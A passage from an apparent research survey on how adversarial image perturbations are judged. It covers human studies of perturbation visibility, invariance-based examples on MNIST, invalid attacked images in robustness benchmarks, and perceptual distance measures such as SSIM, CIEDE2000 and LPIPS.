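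In a second study, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at the same L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They believed that exactly half of the images were altered, but all of them were. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, 30% from the new method's predecessor, and 32% from the new method itself. Because everyone had to choose exactly half, the four rates must average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect each one. The ranking still shows that attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ a lot in visibility.

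Other attacks are much easier to spot. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants saw single images and answered whether each was original or modified. They flagged 8.5% of the clean images as modified, 43% of those altered by DiffAttack, and between 81% and 88.5% of those altered by each of the other three attacks, including the paper's own. The false-alarm rate is close to the 6.9% that Zhao and colleagues found at their smaller budget, so a greater readiness to call images modified can't explain most of the difference in detection between the two studies. Differences in the attacks, the pictures or the screens might explain it. Because the sample was so small, the paper treats its figures as only a directional signal.

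When people could compare the altered panda with the original, the median participant noticed a change of about four brightness steps, while viewers without the original missed most images with changes of up to eight steps. Having the original probably explains part of this difference, but the attacks and photographs also differed. A controlled test would give the same images to two groups, one with the originals and one without.

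### Comparisons with everyday edits

One can compare an attack with ordinary edits that people tolerate, instead of asking viewers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 that changes a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. The two ordinary edits are saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels and stretching it back to size.

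They used two automatic measures designed to follow perception: LPIPS, for which lower means more similar, and SSIM, for which higher does.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255, average | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

On average, the attack changes an image more than the JPEG does and less than the crop does, by both measures. The size of the change varies widely between images, and the most altered one had an LPIPS of 0.385, about five times that of the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but "make no claim of invisibility", and say that a minority of the altered images look different on close inspection.

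The comparison with JPEG depends on how well the measures track what people see. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that JPEG compression got lower LPIPS values than the paper's own attack "despite introducing significant artifacts". Such artifacts are probably slight at the high JPEG quality that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used, but a low LPIPS value alone doesn't show that they are.

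The crop is a misleading benchmark for a different reason. It moves edges slightly, so many pixels no longer line up with the original, and the change is sizeable by both measures. A viewer who flips between the two versions may see the picture jump, but someone who sees only the cropped photograph will find almost nothing unusual in it. An attack with the same LPIPS value can leave a faint pattern on a clear sky or a plain wall, which a viewer could find suspicious without having seen the original.

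## When a small change alters what the image shows

A person can notice a change to an image of a cat and still see a cat. To find out whether a change within the budget can alter the correct label, researchers therefore have to ask people what the altered image shows. Sharif and colleagues did this with 399 participants in 2018 and found that two changes of about the same size can have very different effects on what people see.

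### Equal changes with different effects

They ran one study for each of three norms and split each study's participants into three groups. The first group saw original images. The second saw images that an attack program had altered to fool a network but not people. The third saw images altered by about the same amount, but in a way meant to mislead people as well. Participants chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

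The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. For the second group of images, a saliency-map attack caused the network to misclassify 68 of them, changing 4.90% of the pixels on average. For the third, a team member edited all 75 by hand, checking the network's output along the way, and changed 4.48%. The L2 and L∞ studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 thumbnails, with changes of 6 and 0.1 respectively. In both, a program made the altered images, keeping the second group similar to the originals as measured by SSIM and making the third group dissimilar.

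The table shows how often people gave the original's label.

| Images and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4.5–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the first row, two alterations changed roughly the same number of pixels, but people almost always identified the original digit correctly after one and almost never did after the other.

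The edited digits and thumbnails seem to have misled people in different ways. People were nearly as confident about the edited digits (4.19 on average) as about the originals (4.47), so they presumably saw a different digit clearly. With the thumbnails, average confidence fell from over 4.3 to about 3, so many of them had probably become hard to make out without coming to look like anything else.

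One objection is that the limits on changes to the CIFAR-10 images were too loose. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual limit of eight, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to mislead people with smaller changes, but reply that a tighter limit may also exclude real attacks, including the ones shown to their second group.

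The strength of this reply depends on the norm and the network. It works well for L0, because the program needed to change slightly more pixels to fool the network than the editor needed to change to redraw the digit, so a limit low enough to exclude most of the redrawn digits would also exclude many of the attacks. For L2 and L∞, it holds mainly for robust models, such as the two networks in these studies. Attackers can fool ordinary networks with changes far below 0.1, so a lower limit would still cover most attacks on them.

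Sharif and colleagues claim that the budgets permit such images, so a program could produce one while staying within the norm's limit. They stress that they are not claiming such images appeared in earlier papers.

### Invariance examples

The network may have been right to change its answer on the hand-edited digits. A network can instead fail by keeping its old answer when the image now shows something else. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls such images invariance-based adversarial examples.

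Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can also run backwards, from its output to the image that produced it. Some of its output values are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The others carry the rest of the information about the image and don't affect its classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with all the other values from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

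The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as that of some well-known networks of the time, so it was not simply a bad classifier. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

These images can differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit, because without one the attack is trivial when the attacker needs to preserve only the model's final answer. Any ordinary 3 that the model happens to misread as an 8 would count as an altered 8. In their definition, x is an original that the model classifies correctly, F is the model and O is the labelling oracle. An altered image x̂ is an invariance example if

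1. F(x̂) = F(x), so the model keeps its answer;
2. O(x̂) ≠ O(x), so the true label changes, and x̂ still shows something that has a label;
3. ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

They call the usual kind, in which the model's answer changes and the true label is assumed to stay, a sensitivity example.

The second condition leaves out images that people can no longer recognise at all. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* studies a related problem, in which an image is changed greatly but the model keeps its original answer. It describes whether robustness to small changes also helps against such large changes as an open question.

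Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple case to show why resisting the usual attacks is not enough. A classifier that labels every image "3" has no sensitivity examples, because its label never changes. But if a 3 is altered into a 5, the classifier will still label it "3".

The other case is more realistic. Before classifying a digit, a classifier turns every pixel darker than the midpoint black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust to L∞ changes, because most of them do not push a pixel across the midpoint. But an attacker can add strokes in a grey just below the midpoint. People may then see a 4 where there was a 1, while the classifier still converts the image to the same black-and-white picture.

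### Turning one digit into another

To make invariance examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the nearest image of another class. Their L0 program works as follows, here for a picture of an 8:

1. It takes the training images of all other digits and makes many versions of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, slanted, or resized.
2. It picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In their example this is a 3.
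3. It marks the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range, and sorts them into clusters.
4. It applies different combinations of clusters to the 8. With three clusters there are eight combinations.
5. A separate network, trained to generate digits, scores how plausible each result is as a digit of the new class, and the program uses the scores to choose one.

Alignment matters in the first step because two digits with similar shapes can share few pixels if one is slightly tilted. The clusters are useful because most of the difference between an 8 and a 3 may not be needed to turn one into the other. In the example, only one cluster was needed to open the left side of the 8, and the others thickened or moved strokes. Choosing among clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average.

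The L∞ program is simpler. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards that digit as far as the L∞ limit allows. Neither program depends on the model under attack, so Tramèr and colleagues could collect one set of labels from people and use it to test every model.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them ordinary MNIST digits and half altered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. One author also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the alteration.

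| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The labels were reliable. All the people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The successful L0 changes affected an average of 25.9 pixels, or 3.3% of the image. The paper's breakdown of the L0 results contains a small error. It lists 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 instead of 100.

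The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the automatic search missed. A person who knows what makes a 4 look like a 9 can change what an image shows far more often, within the same size limit, than a program that blends two pictures. The automatic figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often such a change is possible. The figures for handmade changes may also be too low, because they show only what one person managed.

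### Robust models and the relabelled digits

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several models and counted how often each model's label matched the one people gave. The table compares this with the usual robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. Both columns are for L∞ changes of 0.3. ABS and Binary-ABS are models designed to resist attacks, and Binary-ABS turns its input into pure black and white.

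| Model | Original label kept under attack | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network (Madry and colleagues) | 92% | 0% |

The two models that look best by the usual measure never agreed with people. The percentages in the last column are rough because only about 21 digits had a new label at this budget. But the L0 results, which are based on about 55 digits, follow the same pattern. The ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of those digits, while the three models most robust to L0 changes agreed on only 27% to 47%.

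The certified model, guaranteed to be 87% accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.4, did no better. Across all 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, including those that people still read as the original, it gave the original label 96% of the time, and its labels matched people's only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

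The proof remains valid, since it concerns only whether the model's answer changes, and in the experiment the answer hardly ever did. But if an attacker takes a digit that the proof covers and redraws it within the budget so that people read it differently, the model is certain to keep its original answer and be wrong. The attacker can know this without running the model.

### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

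Tramèr and colleagues explain these results with a general argument about distances. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

ε*(x) = min ‖v‖ such that O(x + v) is a different class from O(x)

In an invented example, suppose an L∞ change of 0.35 can turn a certain handwritten 3 into a 5, so ε* for that image is 0.35. Raising the black background by 0.45 is a larger change, but the image still shows a 3, now on a grey background. A model that is robust up to 0.3 may still misread the 3 on grey, which is a sensitivity error. A model that is robust up to 0.45 reads that image correctly but must also label the 5 as a 3, which is an invariance error.

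No budget avoids both risks for this image, because a harmful change is smaller than a harmless one. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer than images of other classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

A model could in principle avoid both errors, since a perfect classifier would label both pictures correctly. That classifier would not be robust in the usual sense at a budget of 0.45, because its answer would change when the 3 became a 5. The argument shows only that requiring the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance cannot by itself produce such a classifier.

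Experiments with a range of training budgets support this. The larger the L∞ budget in training, the less often the model agreed with people on the relabelled digits. Even models trained with a budget below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Changes that small are unlikely to turn one digit into another, so the trade-off argument alone does not explain this result.

Training a network against alterations up to a given size also makes it excessively invariant to larger ones, but hardly more robust to them. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of attacked digits at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. Yet training at 0.2 was enough to make a model worse than an ordinary network on the relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

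### Why overly robust models score well

These models do well on ordinary digits, even though a model that ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 would be expected to do badly on them. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the data set is too uniform. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly pure black and white, so neither the training nor the test images include the redrawn digits that would expose the fault.

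In such a collection, a model can rely on clues that have little to do with what makes a digit an 8, such as the number of pixels brighter than the midpoint. This number depends on the pen, so it should be a poor guide to handwriting in general, but within MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well. It also survives L∞ changes of 0.4, so robust training does not penalize a model for using it.

In a simplified task, each input has two features. The first, x₁, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is either +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ matches the sign of x₁ only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time, but in the tidied data set it matches 99% of the time.

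An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, because any change above 0.5 is enough. Reversing x₂ would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that looks only at x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of 99% on the tidied data. But the attacker can now change the true label of every input while the classifier's answer stays the same. (The full version has many further weak features, which explain why ordinary training produces models that are too sensitive.)

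If this diagnosis is right, more varied training images should help. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted digits, attacked them, and trained networks on the resulting images. These networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but for large budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained directly on the relabelled digits, using MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of the same network.

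| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on invariance examples by 22 points. Combined training recovered 13 of those points but lowered accuracy on the usual attacks by ten. This seems to improve the trade-off without removing it. It worked only when the network was trained on both kinds of example at the same time. When Rauter and colleagues added the invariance examples after adversarial training had finished, accuracy on sensitivity examples fell to 52.1%.

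The labels also had to come from people. Ten participants labelled 500 automatically altered digits for the training. When the network learned instead from the generating program's labels, many of which were wrong, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. The method is therefore labour-intensive, because people must do a job that norms let researchers automate.

### Invalid images on CIFAR-10

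All of this concerns handwritten digits and the large L∞ budgets used for them. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. They expected models for photographs to fail similarly once they became robust enough. They illustrated the problem by replacing a small object in an ImageNet photograph, a goldfinch, with a pineapple. The L2 distance between the two images was 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

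Four years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provided evidence from CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The team trained a network that set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team labelled these 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, which can interpret images, served as a fourth judge.

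An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. Requiring two judges reduced the effect of lucky guesses, and the exception allowed for images that one careful viewer could read. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer recognisably showed what their label named. So about 28% of the network's apparent mistakes were on images that people could not reliably label either.

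For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. One horse, for example, had acquired features that made people see another animal. The benchmark counts the model's answer as an error even though people give the same one, as it does with a redrawn 3 that the model classifies as a 5. Bartoldson and colleagues call the rest of the invalid images ambiguous, because no clear object was left.

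### The estimated human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. They assumed that people would get right all 7,371 images that the network got right, and added the average number that the three people got right among the other 2,629. This implies that the three people were right, on average, on about 64% of the images that fooled the network.

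The assumption about the 7,371 images is generous, because nobody looked at them. Some may now show something else even though the network's answer stayed the same. Those would be invariance examples, which this procedure cannot find because it starts with images the network misclassified. Human accuracy might therefore be lower than 90%, and more than 727 images might be invalid.

However, the attack does not account for all of the errors people made. On the unattacked versions of the same 2,629 images, their accuracy was about 25 points higher but still only near 89%, so some of the thumbnails were evidently hard to begin with. The paper also acknowledges that three people from one team are a small sample.

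A separate calculation also arrived at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted a formula to their losses under attack. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow without limit, the first two terms vanish, leaving only E, which they estimate at 0.48. They convert loss to accuracy with a linear formula, roughly 1.26 − 0.75·L, so the limit on accuracy is about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

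The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but either could easily be off by a few points, because one extrapolates a curve far beyond any existing network and the other depends on three people's judgement. The finding that some attacked images are invalid does not depend on the curve.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This is fairer than penalising a network for images that people can't label, but it removes only images on which the network failed. A balanced correction would also remove any invalid images among the network's apparent successes. Since AutoAttack alters each image to fool a particular network, the same photograph may become invalid in a test of one network but not in a test of another.

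### Changing what people see in photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had already found a stronger effect on ImageNet photographs with a higher limit on the size of the alteration (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023). They altered pictures from nine broad animal categories by attacking either an ordinary network or one trained to resist L2 changes. They then showed each picture to online participants for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of the nine categories.

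With an L2 budget of 30, attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. But when the attacks were made on a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

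The short viewing time probably isn't the main reason for the effect, which was much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This distinguishes the result from the small biases that other experiments have found in people who still name the original object. The starting picture also mattered little. Alterations aimed at a category succeeded 55% of the time on photographs from the internet and 70% on pure noise.

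Gaziv and colleagues describe an L2 distance of 30 as small because people's answers stay stable under random changes of that size, and because two natural photographs are usually much further apart. Their experiment shows that people, like networks, can be stable under random changes and still change their answers when a change of the same size is well chosen. But 30 is ten times the L2 budget of 3.0 that other researchers use for ImageNet, and spread evenly over the picture it would move every value by about 20 brightness steps. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary ImageNet tests produce invalid images at anything like this rate.

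### Why attacks on robust models add visible objects

An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that mean nothing to people. An attacker can change the network's output by adjusting those patterns without visibly changing the picture. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore patterns that a small change can overwrite, so it must rely on coarser features, such as the outline of a head or the texture of fur.

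To change this network's answer, the attacker has to change those features. If the target is "dog", the gradient points towards a more dog-like muzzle, and people also use muzzles to recognise dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues saw attacks on their network alter edges, textures and colours in the important parts of a picture. The explanation also fits Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, where alterations within the same budget had little effect on people when one network guided them and a large effect when the other did.

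The changes that mislead robust networks only partly overlap with those that mislead people. People typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did to be misled equally often. More robust training did not keep improving the match, since attacks on a network trained at an L2 budget of 10 misled people less efficiently than attacks on the one trained at 3.

If the explanation is right, better defences will make the usual benchmark less accurate. As meaningless patterns cause fewer errors, a growing share of the remaining errors should be on images whose content really has changed. Attacks used in training may also change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the weaker attack used in training turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training a network to label that picture a horse teaches it to ignore a difference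 that people can see.

### Later defences and checks

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a defence that adds a component to adversarially trained networks. The component compares an image's features with typical features of each class, and Wang reports that it makes leading models more robust. Because it can block the gradients that standard attacks need, Wang had to design a new attack to test it. The resulting scores are hard to compare directly with those on the leaderboard.

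Some later researchers have included people in their tests, though not always to check labels. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for instance, includes a suspicion test that uses photographs of birds with L∞ changes of 1/255 to 8/255.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checks whether people can still label its attacked images correctly. The attack lays geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each level of difficulty, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level. The paper takes this as confirmation that the attacked pictures are valid. This is good evidence for the set as a whole, but average accuracy could still be 93% if one picture in every 25 were invalid.

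## Distances built to follow perception

The redrawn digits showed that an image can change category while its Lp distance from the original stays small. Slight rotations and shifts cause the opposite problem, because they leave the object recognisable but make every Lp distance large. Sharif and colleagues reprinted rotated and shifted pictures of a dog and a horse in which nearly all the pixel values had changed. Each picture was at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, while the usual limit for such thumbnails is 0.5.

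Norms behave this way because they compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. If a thumbnail of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black value turns white and every white value turns black. The L2 distance is then 55.4, the largest possible for a thumbnail, although a viewer would still see the same stripes.

Defences built around norms have the same gap. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks on a tenth of the ImageNet categories, with several kinds of attack set to be about equally visible. A network trained against L∞ changes kept the correct label on 55.7% of images under an L∞ attack, but on only 4.6% under StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

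As Sharif's team puts it, a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A better distance would be small for the turned horse and large for the redrawn digit.

### Structural similarity

The oldest popular alternative is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two patches by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

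Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values of the two patches, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Programs usually calculate SSIM for many patches and average the results. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

Unlike any Lp norm, SSIM reflects how a busy background hides noise. The following hypothetical examples use patches with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5, and ignore SSIM's two constants. Raising every value by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes a patch by the same amount in L2, but its effect on SSIM depends on the patch. SSIM is 0.95 for a strongly textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.33 for a nearly flat one with a standard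 deviation of 0.05.

SSIM still compares pixels at the same position, though. For the shifted stripes, the averages and contrasts are identical, but the covariance is as negative as it can be, so SSIM is −1. Real pictures are less extreme, but Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly turned copy.

They also found that SSIM can rate a picture with a different subject as closer to the original than a noisy copy of the original. The portrait with the swapped face scored 0.95 against its original, while the original with random noise added scored only 0.87. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. This is probably because most of the picture stayed the same, and the average weights a face no more than the wall behind it.

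Moving the threshold does not help much. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 for L∞ changes of 8/255. A limit loose enough to admit a typical attack of that size would also admit both the swapped face and the different animal. (SSIM values from different collections are only roughly comparable.)

### Earth mover's distance

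Earth mover's distance, which many papers call Wasserstein distance, handles shifts more sensibly. It treats the brightness in each image as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Work is the amount of brightness moved multiplied by how far it travels. The basic form requires both images to have the same total brightness.

If a single white pixel on a black background moves one place, the distance is 1, and if it moves ten places, the distance is 10. The L2 norm of the change is 1.41 in both cases, because one pixel has turned black and another white.

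A small rearrangement can still change a digit. Suppose a handwritten 3 has ink equivalent to 100 fully white pixels. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel leaves it a 3 but gives a distance of 100. Taking ten pixels' worth of ink from the thicker strokes and moving it five pixels, to close the open side and make an 8, gives a distance of only 50.

### Colour as people see it

Another weakness of norms is that equal changes in red, green and blue do not look equal. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, demonstrate this with a small square of bright green. They add random noise of up to 15 brightness steps to the green values of one copy and the same noise to the blue values of another. The noise is visible only in the first copy, although every Lp norm is the same for both.

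Zhao, Liu and Larson measure colour differences with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination. The formula converts each pixel to lightness, chroma (roughly, how vivid the colour is) and hue, then combines the differences in all three using weights fitted to large studies of human viewers. The distance for the whole image is the L2 norm of the colour differences at all the pixels.

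Zhao, Liu and Larson then rewrote Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise this colour distance instead of the ordinary L2 norm. With the longest search, the new attack's average L2 norm was about a third larger than the old one's and its L∞ norm was 84% larger, but its colour distance was 41% smaller. The growth in the norms is more interesting than the fall in colour distance, which the attack was built to minimise. They expect the most benefit in attacks designed to produce a confident wrong answer, which need larger changes, and do not claim a dramatic benefit when changes are small.

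Because the distance adds up the differences at each pixel separately, it is as sensitive to a one-pixel shift as a norm is, and like a norm, it ignores where the changes are.

Colour and structure can also give conflicting rankings. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way of altering photographs to make it harder for other people's AI systems to turn them into videos. The method makes some of its changes in Lab, a colour space designed around human vision, and the paper argues that these are less noticeable to people even though they lower SSIM. Of the six methods compared in the paper, its own has the worst SSIM, at 0.80, but the third-best score under LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. Both scores are computed by formula, so they don't show which ranking viewers would agree with.

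### Learned distances

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares how a trained network responds to the two images, in the hope that a network good at recognising objects has come to respond to roughly what people see. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the calculation goes like this:

1. A program runs both images through an image classifier and records the responses of its internal layers.
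2. At each position in a layer, it rescales the responses so that their L2 norm is 1.
3. It divides each layer's responses by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. It joins all the responses to an image x into one long list, φ(x).

The distance is then an ordinary L2 norm, applied to the responses instead of the pixels:

d(x, x̂) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₂

The developers of LPIPS also gave the responses weights fitted to human choices. Viewers saw an image and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. On a separate set of such choices, LPIPS agreed with viewers more often than SSIM or L2 did. Laidlaw's team leaves the weights out, because LPIPS works well without them.

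To find out whether LPIPS also works for adversarial images, they ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, and answered whether the images were the same or different. One image in each pair was a photograph and the other an attacked version of it. The researchers used seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, including L2 and L∞ changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also included pairs of identical images, which participants called different only 4.1% of the time.

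Across the kinds and strengths of attack, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Even when computed using a network with random, untrained parameters, LPIPS matched the answers better than L2 did.

That is good evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by how visible they are. It is weaker evidence about single images, because averaging over a group of pairs removes most of the variation between photographs. A distance could rank the groups almost perfectly and still be wrong about which of two attacked photographs of a panda looks more altered to a viewer.

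One can also use LPIPS as an attacker's budget. Putting an image back inside an L∞ budget is trivial, but for LPIPS there is no such shortcut, since the limit itself depends on a network. One of the attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracts a penalty whenever the image goes too far:

maximise loss(x̂, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̂) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget ε and grows steadily beyond it. The program adjusts λ until it finds an image that fools the classifier and stays within the budget.

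Training a network on attacks of this kind also helped against types of change that were not used in its training. The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly. "All five" counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under each of five attacks: L∞, L2, JPEG-like changes, spatial distortion and recolouring.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ attack | Spatial distortion | All five |
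|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ changes | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| L2 changes | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 12.3 |
| LPIPS-limited changes | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 |

Laidlaw's team explains the gain by measuring the attacks. Attacks of similar visibility had similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp norms, so an Lp budget large enough to cover them all would have been huge. The improvement comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images, where the network in the last row scores nine points below the one in the first row. Its accuracy was only 2.4% under the strongest LPIPS-limited attack.

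### Do the alternatives beat norms?

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues compared fifteen measures of image quality with the three usual norms. They altered twelve ImageNet pictures with six attacks at five strengths, producing 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

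The table shows some of the results. Rank correlation measures only whether people and the formula put the images in the same order. Before computing the linear correlation, the researchers fitted a curve that converts each measure to the rating scale.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
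| VSI | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for adversarial images and that the quality measures are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for L∞ but hardly for L2, which ordered the images better than SSIM and most of the other measures did. Only MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) did better than L2. PSNR, the runner-up, is not really an alternative to L2 because it is the average squared pixel change on a logarithmic scale. For images of equal size, the two always give the same order, so their rank correlations are identical.

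L2 probably did well because the test was easy. All six attacks follow the gradient of the same network, and their strengths ranged from invisible to very annoying. When changes are broadly alike and differ mainly in strength, nearly any measure of size will order them correctly.

The just-noticeable alterations that Sen and colleagues collected are a harder test because they are of much more varied kinds. None of SSIM, earth mover's distance or the distance between a network's responses gave these alterations roughly equal distances, and all three fitted people's answers less well than the L3 norm did.

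This result need not contradict the 0.94 for LPIPS, because the two studies tested different things. A measure can rise with visibility on average and still give unequal distances to changes that people notice at the same point. There are also many ways to compare a network's responses, so the failure of one does not rule out the others. I would not call either result decisive for learned distances in general.

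Sharif and colleagues point out that combining several measures does not automatically solve the problem. If an altered image must have both a small L2 norm and a high SSIM, the slightly turned horse is still excluded because it fails both conditions. If meeting either condition is enough, the swapped face is accepted because of its high SSIM.

### When the measure itself is attacked

A learned distance has a weakness that L2 doesn't, because it depends on a network's responses. Adversarial perturbations are small changes that shift those responses a lot. An attacker with access to φ can follow its gradient to give an invisible change a large distance or a visible change a small one. The attacker could use the second method to pass off a damaged picture as a faithful copy.

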